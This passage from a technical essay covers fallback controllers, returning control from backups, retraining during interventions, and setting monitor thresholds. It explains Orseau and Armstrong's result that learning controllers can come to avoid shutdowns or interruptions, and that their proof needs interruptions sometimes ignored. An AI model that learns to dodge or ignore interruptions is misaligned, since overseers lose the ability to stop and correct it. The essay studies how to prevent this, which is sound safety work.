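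By 22 October, engineers had repaired the fault and tested the repair with a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer examine the possible orders of events. The original design was correct, but small later changes had introduced the fault. The repair reached the first region by 24 October and every region by 28 October, when the automation was running normally again.

Amazon was less strict with the load balancers' automatic failover. It turned failover back on at 14:09 on the day of the outage, four and a half hours after disabling it, while engineers were still working on a limit to how much capacity failover could remove. The health checks were reliable again by then, but failover could still overreact if they became misleading again. This was a reasonable risk, because without failover nothing would have automatically directed traffic away from a zone that really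 failed.

### How Simplex systems switch back

In the original Simplex design, the high-performance controller stayed disabled after an unrecoverable action until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues automated the return of control in Neural Simplex. For an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the software simulates the neural controller's next several steps and returns control if none of them would trigger the backup. For a simulated rover, the software returns control once the rover is far enough from any obstacle.

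The rover's rule is easy to work through. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. It must also keep 0.2 m clear of obstacles, plus 1 cm for anything that protrudes between its sensors' lines of sight. The backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m at that speed. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, so the backup cannot be needed again immediately. (The paper's general formula for this rule mistakenly uses the largest distance to a state that would trigger the backup instead of the smallest, but the rover's own formula is correct.)

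Phan and colleagues point out that the return rule does not affect safety, because the decision module resumes checking every action from the first step after the return. Returning too early only causes another switch. Their argument holds only if the decision module can recognise every unrecoverable action. The community centre has no such check, so an early return there leaves people sitting in the cold.

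### Returning from one of several backups

Jäger and colleagues, whose delivery robot has two backups, need rules for three kinds of switch. The main controller hands over when neither backup could recover from its next action. One backup may hand over to the other only if the other has a shorter worst-case recovery time, so the two cannot alternate indefinitely. Control returns to the main controller when

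xᵀPx ≤ αc

where x contains the robot's sideways and heading errors, P is a precomputed matrix, and c marks the edge of a small region around the path. The factor α, between 0 and 1, adds hysteresis by shrinking that region.

In a realistic simulation, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1 made no systematic difference. The region for return probably lies so far inside the recoverable region that the gap between them is wide even without α.

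The time until return varied much more. With a look-ahead of 15 steps on the physical robot, the backup designed for higher speed stayed in charge for an average of 2.0 seconds on a gentle curve and 12.7 seconds on the tightest one. The slower backup averaged 2.2 and 2.8 seconds on the same curves. In one test of the pair with a shorter look-ahead, a single intervention lasted more than a minute. A strict return rule can thus keep a fallback in charge for a long time if the fallback struggles to meet it.

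*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses several backups to keep the system safe within a limit on resources. Each backup works with a different interval between readings, and a switching policy chooses among them.

### Retraining while the backup is in charge

Returning control makes more sense if the controller has improved in the meantime. In Neural Simplex, the neural controller keeps proposing actions while the backup is in control. Software simulates each proposed action for one step and uses the result to retrain the network, with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions.

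Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 starting positions. The backup took over in 456 runs and controlled the rover for about 71,000 steps, each of which provided one update to the network. They then tested successive versions of the network without a backup, running each version from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
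|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

This was far more effective than extending the original training by three million samples, probably because the updates came from situations that the rover had met. However, timeouts increased before they fell, so an operator who watched only the unrecoverable actions would have missed a temporary loss of performance. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing. Retraining produces a new controller, which needs the checks in the third condition before it returns.

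The network learned from its own proposals because data on a fallback's actions contains little about the controller's mistakes. In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained one set of controllers on data in which the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable one. These controllers were never penalized for their mistakes, and all of them produced an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs, after about 15 of 500 steps on average. Controllers trained with penalties for their own unrecoverable actions produced none.

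Damare and Roy nevertheless prefer to retrain on the backup's actions, because this requires no simulation and so takes less computation. Their network is already trained, and they keep its initial training samples in the pool, whereas the failed pendulum controllers had learned only from recoverable actions. Copying the backup may therefore be enough to refine a trained controller, even though it is a poor way to train one from scratch.

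### What a controller learns from interruptions

A controller that keeps learning may also learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, people shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners still value carrying boxes in more than sorting them.

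An abstract example in their proof also fits the tank. Suppose filling the tank high with cheap electricity earns 1 point per step, keeping it half full earns 0.9, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Filling it high is then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and keeping it half full is worth 1.8. If the fallback takes over at least half the time after the tank has filled, and earns nothing for that step, filling it high is worth at most 1.75: 1 for the first step, 0.25 for the second, and 0.5 for all later steps. A controller that includes the interruptions in its estimate will therefore keep the tank half full, even if every interruption was a false alarm. It then causes no more breaches, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

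Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a method has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both store an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step they move that value towards a target:

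- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a″)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, even if the system takes a different one. Sarsa uses a″, the action the system actually takes, so if the fallback chooses a″, its poor result lowers the value of the earlier action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if a″ is instead an action the controller would have chosen in s′.

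What the controller learns from an interruption depends on how engineers record the data. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change in the controller's action, so they credit the fallback's reward to the fallback's action. If a training record instead pairs that reward with the controller's rejected proposal, even a Q-learning controller will learn that the proposal was bad.

### Assumptions that infrastructure may not meet

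The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a controller that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A system may be unable to return to its earlier state after a pump house floods, and no operator would let a controller try every action in every state. The proof also assumes that the controller stores separate values in a table, while most modern controllers use neural networks.

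The proof also makes the strange assumption that the system must sometimes ignore an interruption, because otherwise the controller might never explore the states that interruptions keep it from reaching. The probability of obeying must rise towards 1 over time. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is 1 − c/ln t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and a step every five minutes, the tank's software would still ignore about 9 per cent of interruptions after a year. A smaller c reduces the share but never to zero, so the method is unsuitable for the overflow valve. Operators could still use it in a simulator, where a flood does no harm.

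Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, can be made safely interruptible. They also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance every night at 2:00. A good controller should prepare for those rather than ignore them, for instance by leaving the tank at a suitable depth.

A later paper, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi et al., 2018), relaxes another assumption, that the controller perceives its surroundings perfectly, and adds an adversary who can create dangerous situations. It finds a trade-off between how likely the controller is to eventually follow the best policy and how likely it is to escape such a situation. The problem is also harder when several controllers learn side by side, because interrupting one changes what the others experience.

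Neural Simplex, by contrast, deliberately teaches the controller to avoid actions that trigger the backup. The two approaches suit different monitors. In Neural Simplex, a trigger means the backup might not be able to recover, so a penalty teaches the controller about a real danger. Nearly all breaches of the tank's prediction monitor are false alarms, so penalising them all would mostly teach the controller to avoid harmless situations. An operator should penalise only the breaches a reviewer has confirmed as dangerous, and otherwise prevent interruptions from affecting what the controller learns.

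### Changing thresholds after a review

Confirming that a danger was real is hard because a successful fallback leaves no damage as evidence. When the valve shut the tank's inlet at a reading of 9.62 m, nothing happened afterwards, so a hurried reviewer might record a false alarm. The reviewer should instead simulate the learned controller's logged proposal, which in this case could have flooded the pump house.

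What to change depends on the finding:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Real danger, breach in time | Repair the cause and leave the threshold alone |
| Real danger, breach too late | Lower the threshold or add a monitor that reacts earlier |
| Real danger, wrong fallback or reviewer | Correct the escalation map |
| False alarm from a broken sensor | Repair the sensor |
| False alarm by chance, at the expected rate | None |
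| Many more false alarms than expected | Recalibrate the monitor or update its model |

The case in the fifth row will be the most common. The tank's threshold was chosen with about nine false alarms a month expected, so one more adds almost no information.

Adding an alarm after every incident can also do harm. According to Kazuya's transcript, hundreds of alarms went off for one DynamoDB team during the outage. One of them pointed directly to the cause, but engineers needed 15 minutes to find it among the rest. Surfing Complexity's commentary on the talk, *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), discusses Howard's advice to consider how alarms will work in a large future incident instead of reacting only to the last one. Reviewers should therefore be able to remove or combine alarms as well as add them.

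### Pressure to loosen

Critics of such reviews can object that operators will use them to loosen a threshold after every false alarm. Suppose the tank's operator raises the prediction threshold by 0.1 cm each time. After nine false alarms, which take about seven months on average, the threshold has risen from 3.09 to 3.99 cm, and the chance of missing a danger at the first check has risen from 5 to 23 per cent. Because real dangers are rare, there is still about a 70 per cent chance that the monitor has not missed any at the first check during those months, in which case every increase will seem to have been right.

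The objection is sound, but banning any loosening of the threshold would not solve the problem, since engineers who cannot reduce false alarms may ignore the monitor or disconnect it. The operator can instead make loosening harder than tightening. A stricter threshold can take effect at once, provided the engineers can handle the extra alarms. A looser one should take effect only on a fixed date, such as the end of the quarter, and only with the consent of someone who neither answers the night calls nor pays for them.

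Whoever approves a looser threshold should first see how it would have performed on the stored log. The log alone is a weak test because a typical year has only four dangers, and a threshold that misses 23 per cent of dangers still has a 35 per cent chance of catching all four. Engineers should therefore add simulated dangers to the log. The looser threshold can also expire after, say, six months, so that someone has to justify it again with newer data.
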